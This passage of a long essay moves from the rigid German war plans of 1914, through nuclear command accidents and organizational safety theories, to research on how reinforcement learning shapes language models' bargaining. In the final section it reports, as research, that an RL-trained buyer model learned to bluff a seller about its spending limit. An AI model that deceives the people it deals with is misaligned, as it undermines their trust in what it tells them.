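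After the war General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section, took Moltke's answer as a slur on his department. In 1925 he published a book of charts and maps to prove that the railways could have handled the move east. He calculated that four of the seven armies assigned to the west could have been in the east by 15 August, leaving three to hold the French.

Staabs had a reputation to defend, and he had years to solve a problem that Moltke had faced in a few minutes. He also solved a different problem, since he planned to move four armies east and the Kaiser had asked to send everything. Nor does his book show how well those armies would have fought in a region where nobody had stocked supplies for them. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that the railways allowed only one deployment. Moltke conceded part of the point that evening when he persuaded the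 Kaiser to let the western deployment finish and then transfer strong forces to the east, which made sense only if the railways were more adaptable than his first answer implied. Van Evera notes that many observers think the German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty.

The largest part of the problem was the German staff's decision in 1913 to stop updating its eastern plan. If the staff had kept the plan current, it could have issued it on the evening of 1 August with some confusion, but each corps would have known what to do. The Austro-Hungarian army had prepared for a similar choice, with one deployment for a war against Serbia and another for a war that included Russia. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, explains that its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, could decide between them as late as the fifth day of mobilization. Until then he could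 stop or reroute the trains without losing much time.

Building a choice into a plan did not guarantee a good decision. Austria-Hungary's first day of mobilization was 28 July, and its fifth was 1 August. Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July, so Conrad knew in time that he needed his troops in Galicia. He still sent his Second Army towards Serbia. When he changed his mind, his railway officers told him that turning it round would cause chaos, so it went on to the Serbian front, got off its trains, and later reboarded for Galicia.

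The Berlin episode shows how few alternatives Germany had, but it did not cause the war. The telegram from London rested on a misunderstanding, and a message from George V cleared it up that night. The Kaiser then told Moltke to do as he liked. By that time Germany had already declared war on Russia.

Even with a perfect eastern timetable, Moltke would have had serious reason to worry about France, which probably would not have stayed out. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second most senior French officer, had written on 30 July that, strategically, France would never find a better occasion, and the Russian attaché in Paris reported "unconcealed joy" in the French general staff. A German army that went east would also have needed a strong force in the west, as the elder Moltke had planned.

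### Why German mobilization included an attack

The French army mobilized and then waited for several days, and the Russian army could have waited much longer. The German plan had no such pause, because units of the standing army were to enter Luxembourg and Belgium before most reservists had reached their regiments. German troops crossed into Luxembourg on 1 August, the day Berlin ordered full mobilization.

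The German army was in a hurry mostly because of Liège. The Belgians could blow up the railway bridges and tunnels there, and the forts around the city had open ground between them. Moltke wrote before the war that the troops could take the city only if they struck before the Belgians had fortified the gaps. The Belgians would start digging as soon as they mobilized, and they would certainly mobilize if Germany did. Every day the German army waited after that would make taking Liège, the first step of its plan, harder.

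German leaders also cited the size of Russia's army as a reason for haste. Jagow said in August that Germany had to act as fast as possible, before Russia had time to mobilize. This was a reason to begin the campaign within weeks, but not within hours. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought for a while that Germany could begin two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary and still finish first, though at other times he too wanted to move early. The attack on Liège could not wait even that long, partly because Moltke had dropped Schlieffen's route through the Netherlands, which would have made his armies less dependent on the city.

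At 4 p.m. on 29 July, before any German troops had entered Belgium, Berlin learned that the Belgians were taking significant military measures. Van Evera's notes list this news as a possible reason both for Bethmann Hollweg's change of course that night and for Moltke's insistence on mobilizing the next day. The same report may have made the chancellor more cautious while giving his chief of staff a reason to hurry.

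### Did leaders know what mobilization meant?

Trachtenberg doubts the popular account of 1914, in which ministers ordered mobilization as a diplomatic gesture and were surprised to find that the generals had tied it to war. He thinks this account has always been attractive because it relieves politicians of blame.

Trachtenberg's best evidence concerns the Russian preliminary measures of 25 July. The Russians tried to hide these measures, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought them harmless. They also knew that the German plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, and that Berlin therefore could not simply watch while Russia prepared. A Russian document from November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready, and on 30 July 1914 the French advised the Russians to announce that they were slowing their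 preparations while continuing them. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that the war was already decided after the meetings of 24 July. Trachtenberg finds that too extreme, but agrees that the Russians knowingly took a great risk.

There is some evidence that leaders were surprised by what mobilization meant. According to Van Evera's notes, Sazonov and the tsar did not learn until late in the crisis that it meant war. Sazonov was certainly naive about the practicalities. He hoped to keep the general mobilization secret, and was reportedly stupefied when the German ambassador arrived at the foreign ministry with one of the red posters from the streets calling up reservists. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, is a better example. He later wrote that he had honestly thought Russian and French mobilization reasonable precautions,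 and he did not press Russia to stop.

Bethmann Hollweg falls between these positions. He said that if Russia mobilized, Germany could "hardly sit and talk any longer" because it would have to strike immediately, so he knew that German mobilization would lead to war. If he learned of the surprise attack on Liège only on 31 July, as Van Evera and others believe, he did not know until then that the war would begin almost at once.

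The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, thinks the focus on who mobilized when is a distraction. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to grow too strong, and France and Russia mobilized because they correctly saw that war was coming. If Copeland is right, better timetables would have changed little. Moltke's conduct on 30 July supports him. At 2 p.m. Moltke telegraphed Vienna, urging mobilization against Russia and promising that Germany would follow. Soon afterwards, before anyone in Berlin knew of Russia's general mobilization, he pressed the German leaders to decide by noon the next day. Bethmann Hollweg's messages to Vienna that morning are harder to reconcile with Copeland's account, unless the chancellor only wanted to avoid a war that included Britain.

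### What survives of "war by timetable"

Van Evera's notes describe the war as "overdetermined" by 30 July. Germany, Russia and France were each on the way to general mobilization, and any one of them would have set off the others, so it is hard to blame the inflexibility of any single plan. Even a Russian partial mobilization that went smoothly would not have changed Moltke's course or the French preparations. Dobrorolsky, who knew the Russian timetables better than almost anyone, wrote in 1923 that war could have been avoided at the time if different men had been in charge of the Russian army.

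Trachtenberg also argues that, contrary to Tuchman's account, there was hardly any peace process for military schedules to interrupt until the last few days. Bethmann Hollweg and Grey began to look seriously for a settlement only after Russian measures had made war look likely. Until then, nobody had thought much about what terms might satisfy Austria-Hungary and still leave Serbia independent. The military steps that cut the negotiations short had also brought them about, because a threat that carries no risk does not persuade anyone. Trachtenberg nevertheless accepts as "largely correct" the claim that Russia's general mobilization stopped a political process that might have produced an agreement.

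Two parts of the timetable argument hold up well. The first is that the German plan made the war larger. Only that plan turned a dispute about Serbia into an invasion of Belgium, which did more than anything else to unite the British government behind intervention. With an eastern plan, Germany would probably still have had to fight France, but on its own frontier, and Britain might have come in later or not at all. The second is that the lack of an eastern timetable limited what a German government could threaten in the months before the crisis. This mattered more than not having the timetable on the evening the Kaiser asked for it.

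The other concerns time. The crisis had begun with Austria's quarrel with Serbia, but the Austrian army could not attack Serbia until 12 August, so on 30 July the diplomats still had almost two weeks. On 31 July Grey was at last ready to tell France and Russia that if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. The historian Luigi Albertini thought that Grey had probably not even drafted that message when Berlin learned of the Russian mobilization. The offer might have failed anyway, since nobody had yet found terms that both Vienna and St Petersburg would accept. But the German plan required capturing Liège within days, and by the time Grey's offer was on its way, the German government could no longer wait for an answer.

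## Nuclear command as a tightly coupled organization

The German plan of 1914 allowed the government a few days at most between mobilization and war. By the 1970s American plans for nuclear war allowed a president a few minutes. William Odom, a general on President Carter's National Security Council staff, noticed the resemblance while reading a history of the outbreak of the First World War. He told a Harvard seminar in 1980 that military organizations in a crisis tend to do what they have organized themselves to do, and that the more he thought about American arrangements, "the more it reminded me of 1914". Paul Bracken, a defence analyst, made the same comparison at length in a book, and the New York Review of Books quoted Odom's remark in its review. Bracken attributed the danger to tight coupling, a term that the sociologist Charles Perrow was using at about the same time for nuclear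 power stations.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, which melted more than half of a reactor core. He summarizes it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. Four things went wrong at once. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the damage worse. About two hours later, a newcomer to the control room worked out what was wrong and saved the rest of the core.

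Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. The first was that its interactions were complex, meaning that parts affected one another in ways the designers had not planned and the operators could not see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in the same way, because a fault in one place can surface somewhere that seems unrelated. Perrow called the opposite kind of interaction linear. On an assembly line, for example, a stoppage in the middle holds up the later stages, and the cause is easy to see.

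The plant was also tightly coupled. The steps in its process followed each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes for a missing part or person. A university is loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. Perrow charted a range of organizations by both properties, and the table gives some of his examples.

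| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear power stations, military early warning, nuclear weapons |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, "military adventures" |

Accidents like the one at Three Mile Island happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets the result spread before anyone understands it. Perrow calls these accidents normal, even if they are very rare, because they follow from how the system was built. He distinguishes them from the much more common accidents that better management could prevent, in which one part breaks or somebody is careless.

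Management is less help with a system accident because tight coupling and complexity need opposite remedies. Tight coupling needs central control, since events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so everyone else has to carry out a standard response at once. But complexity needs discretion lower down, since only the operators nearest the fault have much chance of working out what is happening. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both, and found that managers of risky systems usually chose central control.

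This problem is acute in nuclear forces. Nobody but the president should be able to start a nuclear war, but an enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing the president would be tempted to try. In Bracken's account, the United States dealt with this by passing authority down the chain. If the bomber command lost contact with the president, it could act on its own, and if pilots already in the air then lost contact with the command, they could proceed. This arrangement deters an attack on Washington, but a breakdown in communications during a war would spread the power to fire among people who knew very little about what was happening.

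Perrow argued that backups do not solve the problem either, because every alarm and spare system is another part that can interact with the rest. He concluded that people should redesign some dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, make others much smaller, and abandon a few altogether.

### High-reliability theory

Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick thought this was too gloomy. They studied organizations that had done dangerous work for years with few disasters, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of two American aircraft carriers, and looked for what they had in common. *High reliability organizations*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, quotes Sagan's summary of their view, that organizations "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

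They found that leaders in these organizations put safety first and said so constantly. Several people or devices checked each critical step. On a carrier, at least three people help set the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Crews trained continuously and learned from small mistakes and simulations, because learning from large mistakes would be too dangerous.

They also answered Perrow's dilemma about control by arguing that an organization can centralize its training while decentralizing its decisions. On a flight deck, for example, even the most junior sailor may call off a landing without asking anyone. Weick argued that commanders can delegate this kind of authority if everyone has absorbed the same training, because they can then expect people acting alone to do roughly what headquarters would have ordered.

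### Sagan's nuclear record

Scott Sagan, who had argued with Van Evera over the plans of 1914, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Using formerly classified records of American nuclear operations, he asked which theory better explained each accident or near miss and the armed forces' response to it. He chose a case that looked hard for Perrow's theory. The arsenal's safety record seemed excellent, and the United States had a highly professional military under strong civilian control, as he pointed out in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. If he found serious dangers there, he could expect worse in countries without those advantages.

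Some of his evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and long-range land missiles, went on alert and put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The tenth, an Atlas, was already scheduled for a test flight that week. At four in the morning on 26 October, the crew launched it over the Pacific without further orders from Washington, where officials were anxiously watching the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nobody in the responsible commands had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads at Vandenberg and misread a launch from the same base.

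The launch crew kept to their schedule and broke no rule, much as the Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their sites in the usual pattern. It is harder to say how close this came to disaster. Michael Krepon, who quotes Sagan's account in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), notes that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962. The test could have caused a panic only if the Soviets had learned of the alert at Vandenberg and noticed the launch, but couldn't see where the missile was going.

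The same crisis also produced a serious breach of the safety rules and a false warning of attack. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. On 28 October the air defence command received word that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had put a training tape of an attack into the live system, and the officers on duty learned this only when no explosion occurred in Tampa.

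Sagan's most instructive case began in the late 1950s, when the United States built a radar station at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles. If the link to Thule went dead, officers at home would not know whether a line had failed or war had begun. The air defence command therefore fitted the base with bomb alarms, sensors that would report a nuclear explosion by radio. The Strategic Air Command wanted to be sure and to have its own source of warning, so it also kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to see whether the base was still there. The bomber carried thermonuclear bombs because it was part of the airborne alert, a force that the Air Force kept flying so that a surprise attack could not destroy it on the ground.

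In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed near Thule. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and spread plutonium over a large area, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), but there was no nuclear explosion. One close enough to the base would have cut the radar link, set off the bomb alarms, and silenced the B-52's radio. Officers in Nebraska would have had three apparently separate signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by one American aircraft. Sagan found nobody in the Pentagon or the Strategic Air Command who had imagined this.

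The flights had also done some good. In 1961 the bomber command lost contact with all its warning stations at once. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, the supposedly independent lines all ran through a single relay station in Colorado, and a B-52 near Thule confirmed that there had been no attack. Keeping a bomber there reduced the risk planners had in mind, but it also created a risk they had not considered.

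### Why the same dangers came back

Perrow's explanation rests mostly on the structure of the technology, and Sagan added the politics of the people who run it. Some units within a command care more about readiness, size or promotion than about safety. This can produce unnecessary redundancy, as with the B-52 over Thule, which flew partly so that the Strategic Air Command would not have to rely on another command's sensors.

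Politics also gets in the way of learning. After an accident, senior officers have good reasons to blame the operator, because doing so clears the officers of responsibility and replacing one person is cheaper than replacing a procedure. Operators know this, so they report as little as they can. Strong loyalty, which high-reliability theorists regard as a safeguard, may encourage people to protect the organization's reputation from outsiders. When investigators went to Malmstrom after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out what the officers had done to their missiles.

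Sagan found that commanders changed little afterward. They kept the procedures behind the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Tampa incidents, and repeated many of the same operations during the brief nuclear alert of October 1973. Civilians cancelled the airborne alert after the crash in Greenland, but the Strategic Air Command went on planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises. The journalist Eric Schlosser later wrote about similar risks. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, reviewed Schlosser's work and agreed that the risks had been far greater than officials admitted, and that the need for usable weapons had overridden concern for their safety.

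Sagan did not think the officers were incompetent. In closing pages reproduced on the web page *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that Americans had asked their armed forces to always be ready to fire and never have an accident. He adds that the forces had done this "with less success than we knew", but with more than anyone should have expected.

### What a clean record proves

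No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, and nobody has started a nuclear war by mistake. Critics of Perrow and Sagan begin with this record. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and three co-authors point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that one can read Sagan's near misses as evidence of luck or of robust defences, and that neither normal accident theory nor high reliability theory offers a way to decide.

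The absence of accidental nuclear explosions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, the chance of sixty years without one would be about 55 per cent, but the chance of at least one in the following century would be 63 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, sixty years without one would still occur about one time in twenty. The record shows that the yearly risk was probably below 5 per cent, which does not offer much reassurance when the event is a nuclear explosion. Near misses are therefore worth studying, although each has to be weighed separately, as the Vandenberg launch shows.

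Perrow argued that catastrophes are rare because many conditions must coincide, and usually one is missing. Toxic gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people in 1984, and the American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. In those cases the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. But many computer systems failed at the start of 2000 and the failures stayed small, which persuaded Perrow that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

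Leveson and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of how Perrow sorted his examples. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons, which have very low accident rates, in the most dangerous corner of the chart, and most manufacturing in the safest, though oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. He also classified whole industries, even though two power stations can differ greatly in design. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex a system was from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. These problems undermine his claim that accidents are inevitable in particular industries. They do much less harm to Sagan's argument, because he examined particular arrangements, such as the relay station in Colorado, and did not have to classify anything.

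They also object that Perrow and his opponents both treat redundancy as the main route to safety, although engineers have better methods, such as removing a hazard altogether, separating parts that might interfere with each other, or fitting interlocks that block a dangerous action. Ending the armed flights in 1968 removed a hazard, because bombers with no bombs aboard could not scatter plutonium. Weapons engineers also made improvements of this kind. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes a history by an engineer named Stevens in which flaws in the design of several missiles led safety experts to tighten controls. Parts of the nuclear establishment evidently did learn, and Sagan's pessimism fits commanders better than it fits engineers.

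The high-reliability theorists have the weaker case. They picked organizations with good records and credited those records to the practices they found there, without checking whether organizations with bad records had the same practices. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) also argues that the organizations were loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flying when the weather is bad. If simple, loosely coupled systems turn out to be safe, that supports Perrow's theory.

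Junior sailors may stop a landing but not order one, and stopping is nearly always safe because the aircraft can go round again. Nuclear forces have no equally safe fallback. Holding fire on a false warning prevents a catastrophe, but holding fire on a true one may mean losing the weapons that were meant to deter the attack. Training people to choose the cautious action works only if the organization can agree on which action is cautious.

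### The fires that planners did not count

The optimists rely heavily on learning from mistakes, but no one has ever carried out a nuclear war plan, so planners cannot discover from experience that their figures are wrong. Lynn Eden describes an example in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). A nuclear explosion over a city destroys buildings by blast and also sets fires that can merge into one. For decades American planners calculated the blast damage carefully and left out the fire damage.

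Eden traces the omission to the way the Air Force defined its job. Its doctrine of precision bombing meant picking out particular targets and knocking them down. To learn how much pressure a wall or a bridge could withstand, the Air Force recruited experts, paid for research, and turned the results into routines for assigning weapons to targets. Eden calls this way of defining a problem an organizational frame. Under this frame, nobody was responsible for fire, so the Air Force did not develop the knowledge that would have shown how much fire mattered.

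Leaving fire out of damage estimates could enlarge an arsenal. Suppose, with invented figures, that one warhead destroys buildings by blast out to 4 kilometres and by fire out to 6, covering areas of about 50 and 113 square kilometres. Ignoring overlaps, a planner who counts only blast needs nine warheads to cover an industrial region of 450 square kilometres, while one who also counts fire needs four. Eden concluded that the United States had built far more warheads, and far more destructive ones, than its war planning required. The effect would be smaller against missile silos, which burning cities would not harm, and the services had other reasons to ask for more weapons, including their budgets.

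Civilians did not correct the routine because they hardly saw it. Eden says in *Response to My Critics* (2006) that presidents issue directives on nuclear war but leave the military much freedom over the details, including how to calculate damage. Bethmann Hollweg was in a similar position in 1912. He knew where the army would march but had little say in how. Eden describes a briefing on the war plan at which an audience member asked how many people it would kill. The officer replied that he was talking about "counter-military operations" and went on with his slides.

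Not everyone accepts the science behind her argument. A reviewer in Physics Today objected that no reliable way to calculate the spread of mass fires existed until the 1980s, and that Eden and the physicist Theodore Postol had assumed explosions at heights an Air Force planner would not have chosen. Hugh Gusterson thought a historian of science should not have taken sides in an unresolved dispute. Eden answered that the work of Postol and another physicist, Harold Brode, had convinced her that fire usually reaches farther than blast for the larger weapons and is about as predictable, but she conceded that the two physicists might turn out to be wrong.

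The reviewer explains well why planners ignored fire in 1950, but not why the Pentagon decided in 1992 against using fire calculations that already existed. By then, including fire in the plan would have meant recalculating how many weapons each target needed. Foch's arithmetic had a similar gap, but a French officer who believed it discovered the error within weeks of the start of a war, whereas the nuclear tables have never had a comparable test.

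### Bracken's comparison with 1914

Bracken makes the comparison with 1914 in his book and in an essay, *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*. He argues that the greatest change in nuclear forces over the previous twenty-five years was the move from loose to tight coupling. An ordinary army survives by being loosely coupled, because a general can sacrifice one division to save the rest. Nuclear commanders cannot accept such a loss, since a single submarine might destroy much of the bomber force or kill the national leadership. They therefore react to every small threat immediately and centrally, with responses prepared in advance.

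Two false alarms showed that a small fault in one place could set off military responses in others. In 1979 an operator's mistake sent out a message that the United States was under attack, and ten fighters took off from three bases. In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed and produced a similar message. Crews prepared about a hundred B-52s for take-off, and the airborne command post in the Pacific left its base in Hawaii.

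Officers sorted out both alarms, and some 1,500 others between 1979 and 1982. Bracken therefore does not think a single fault in peacetime is very dangerous, but he worries about several at once during a crisis. One night in November 1956, while Britain and France were attacking Egypt and Soviet troops were crushing a revolt in Hungary, American commanders heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey, that a hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria, that someone had shot down a British bomber there, and that the Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. Each report made the others look more serious, and the NATO war plan at the time called for all-out nuclear attack.

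His comparison with 1914 is about how two such systems react to each other. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American coast. The Strategic Air Command raised the alert at several bases and dispersed its bombers, and Soviet intelligence apparently noticed. Bracken thinks that in a severe crisis each side's precautions would look like preparations to the other, which would respond with more of its own. He believes that Europe's mobilizations interacted in this way in 1914, even though "everything functioned the way it was supposed to," and he describes them as ratchets that could move the continent towards war but not back.

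That observation fits Leveson's work on accidents. She and her co-authors stress that a system can fail even when every part does exactly what its designers asked. When the American spacecraft Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, the movement produced a signal that its software registered as a landing, which shut off the engines while the craft was still falling. Similarly, the Russian and German staffs of 1914 each had sensible reasons for haste, but together they left the diplomats hardly any time.

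The comparison has weaknesses, though. Bracken's claim that political leaders lost control of the momentum fits badly with Trachtenberg's evidence that some of them knew the risk they were taking. Also, only the German mobilization led straight to an attack. Nuclear alerts have not worked like ratchets, since the Soviet submarines returned to their usual positions in 1978 and both governments stood their forces down after the crisis of 1962.

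Perrow's chart suggests another difference. He classed railways as tightly coupled but linear, and a single country's mobilization was both, with thousands of steps in an order the staff knew by heart. Officers in 1914 could predict what their own army would do, though not how the enemy would respond, whereas an officer on duty during a nuclear alarm may not know whether there is an attack. Bracken's analogy fits the way the two sides' systems set each other off better than it fits what happened inside each system. His later essay, *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, extended it to the interlinked command systems of many nuclear states.

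### Where an accident meets a rigid plan

An accident is an outcome that nobody chose, whereas a rigid plan may work perfectly but leave its owners unable to choose anything else. Either can occur without the other: the Thule crash was an accident, but the government could easily stop the bombers' flights and did, while the German plan was rigid and involved no accident. The two problems combine when planners attach a prepared response to a warning and leave too little time to check whether the warning is true. A faulty chip can then set off the plan and start a war.

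Launch under attack is the clearest case. The Soviets knew where American missile silos were, so American planners prepared an option to fire the missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads arrived. Bracken estimates that if the 1980 alarm had gone on a little longer, the president would have had to wake up, leave the White House and decide on retaliation within fourteen minutes. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that Odom advised cancelling the option because the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving in a later strike. The government kept the option anyway.

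Odom had more success in addressing the shortage of options. He said the war plan of the early 1970s gave a president facing an attack two basic choices, releasing 70 to 80 per cent of the arsenal's explosive power or doing nothing. He wrote the final draft of Carter's Presidential Directive 59, which called for a wider range of prepared options. The directive addressed the same kind of shortage that Moltke had created in 1913 by cancelling the eastern deployment, but more options are of little use to a president with no time to choose between them.

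Changes that made one part of the system less tightly coupled sometimes made another part more so. Bombers already in the air did not depend on warning, because a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground. After the Thule crash, the Air Force kept bombers ready on the runways instead, a practice that lasted until 1991 according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. These bombers could escape an attack only if their crews believed the radar and took off within about fifteen minutes. The change removed the risk of armed bombers crashing on patrol but made false alarms matter more.

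The American system still left room to pause before an attack, a safeguard that the German plan to seize Liège lacked. In 1979 and 1980 the automatic steps ended with aircraft on runways or in the air, and firing a weapon still required a person to decide. An officer who suspected a false alarm could wait for a second radar to check the warning.

Sagan proposed loosening the whole system by having the United States and Russia keep very small arsenals, store the warheads away from the missiles, and put civilians in charge of the warheads, as some new nuclear states did. Then a false alarm could at worst set off a slow, visible assembly process that officials could halt. But a country would need hours or days to answer an attack, so its leaders would have to trust that enough of their weapons would survive it.

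## How training shapes the bargaining policies of AI systems

A language model's bargaining policy exists only in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute each next word. Developers set the weights by training, and they mostly learn what policy they have produced by watching the model negotiate, whereas a staff officer in 1914 could read his army's war plan.

Training usually happens in stages. The model first learns to predict text, which includes a great deal of haggling, diplomacy and military history. Developers then train it to be an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people rate as helpful. Some also use reinforcement learning on negotiation itself. The model plays out a negotiation, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the moves in high-scoring negotiations become more likely. In a common version, the model attempts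 the same negotiation several times, and the algorithm makes the moves in attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those in attempts that scored below it less likely.

Nobody tells the model how to bargain, so its policy depends heavily on how the program scores a failed negotiation and on what the model happens to try. If every attempt ends in deadlock and scores zero, the algorithm has no better attempt to strengthen.

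### Assistants that concede too easily

Language models with only general training tend to concede too early. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SocialRL, a method Microsoft researchers developed for training models to negotiate on someone's behalf. Before SocialRL training, their small model of 4 billion weights played a buyer haggling over goods from the classifieds site Craigslist. It mentioned its private target price in more than half of its messages, and only 3 per cent of its opening offers were below that target. In one case, the seller was asking $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The model opened at $209 and paid $275. In a similar game called Marketplace, 62 per cent of its opening messages revealed its spending limit.

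Hua and colleagues blame assistant training, which encourages openness and agreement because the model is normally talking to the person it should help. In a negotiation, those habits lead the model to reveal secrets and lose money. The explanation is plausible, though they did not compare models with and without that training. The problem may also be less severe in stronger models. GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model they tested, captured about 98 per cent of the available gain as a Marketplace buyer.

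An agent like the small model abandons its position under little pressure, the opposite of the German general staff's rigidity. Developers who want a useful negotiator therefore have good reason to make it tougher.

### A buyer trained on price

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) describes training a language model to bargain as a buyer. The model was a version of Qwen3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, that has 30 billion parameters. It practised on 802 real products from Amazon price records, against a copy of the same model that played the seller and stayed fixed during training. Software blocked any response in which the seller went below its own cost, so the buyer could not profit by confusing it into a loss. Neither side knew the other's limit. On each turn the buyer wrote private reasoning,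 a message to the seller, and a formal move such as making an offer, accepting or quitting.

The score for a completed deal was

*R = (B − P) / |B − C|*

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* the price and *C* the seller's cost. Suppose the budget is $50 and the cost is $30. A price of $30 scores 1, a price of $35 scores 0.75, and a price of $50 scores 0. For some products the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, so any deal would lose the buyer money. With a budget of $30, a cost of $50 and a price of $50, the score is −20 divided by 20, or −1. Without the absolute value in the formula, that disastrous purchase would have scored +1. Deadlock and walking away both scored 0. If the buyer offered more than its budget, the negotiation ended at once with a score of −1.

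Liu and colleagues describe four phases over 60 iterations, each a round of practice followed by an adjustment of the weights.

| Iterations | Buyer's opening offers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fell quickly from near the full budget | The buyer paid lower prices |
| 12–20 | Reached a low point | The seller kept refusing, talks dragged on, and fewer ended in a deal than at any other time |
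| 20–30 | Rose slightly and steadied | Deals recovered |
| 30–60 | Fell again | About 90 per cent of possible deals went through, after longer talks |

During the deadlock the average score stalled, because a few very cheap purchases offset many scores of zero. Given how the method works, the deadlock must have ended because some attempts included a slightly better offer that the seller accepted. Those attempts scored above their group's average, so the algorithm made such offers more common.

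Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to improved persuasion. In one example, the model had a budget of $56 to buy a beauty product listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and offered its entire budget on the second turn. The trained model offered $10, then $25, then $30, told the seller that it could go no higher, and bought the product for $30. It still had $26 to spend, so it had learned, in part, to bluff.

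On 128 products it had not seen in training, the buyer closed 92 per cent of possible deals and captured 84 per cent of the gain in those deals. It scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4, the best of the models without this training. The untrained model broke its budget in about 10 per cent of negotiations, but the penalty for overspending nearly eliminated this within the first few iterations.

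### What a failed negotiation costs

The reward for a good price explains why the buyer became tougher, but how tough it should become depends on the penalty for deadlock. Suppose an agent can settle for a certain 0.6 or make a demand that has a 70 per cent chance of yielding 0.9 and otherwise ends in deadlock. With no penalty for deadlock, the demand is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on average, and training will favour it. With a penalty of 0.2, the average falls to 0.63 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.57, and training will favour the settlement. The two choices are equal when the penalty is 0.1.

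More generally, if deadlock has a payoff of −*c*, the tough demand has the higher expected payoff only when its chance of success is above (0.6 + *c*) / (0.9 + *c*).

| Cost of deadlock | Chance of success the tough demand needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 10 | 97% |

Scoring deadlock at zero is reasonable for a shampoo buyer who can go to another shop. It also trains the buyer to walk away when the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget. In a strike or an international crisis, however, each side can lose far more from deadlock than the disputed issue is worth. An agent trained with no penalty for deadlock will risk it too often in those settings.

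Liu and colleagues also tested the trained buyer against a stronger seller, GPT-5.4, which it had never met. The trained buyer closed 75 per cent of the possible deals, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed 91 per cent. The trained buyer still had the higher average score, 0.41 to 0.18, because its deals were much better. GPT-5.4 would have scored higher only if each failed deal had brought a loss of more than about 1.4 times the whole gain at stake. Shoppers don't lose that much when a purchase falls through, but the governments of 1914 lost many times more when their negotiations failed.

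### Why similar training produced a softer seller

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) also scored deadlock at zero, but their models ended up no tougher than they had started. They trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two steps. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then practised by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1.

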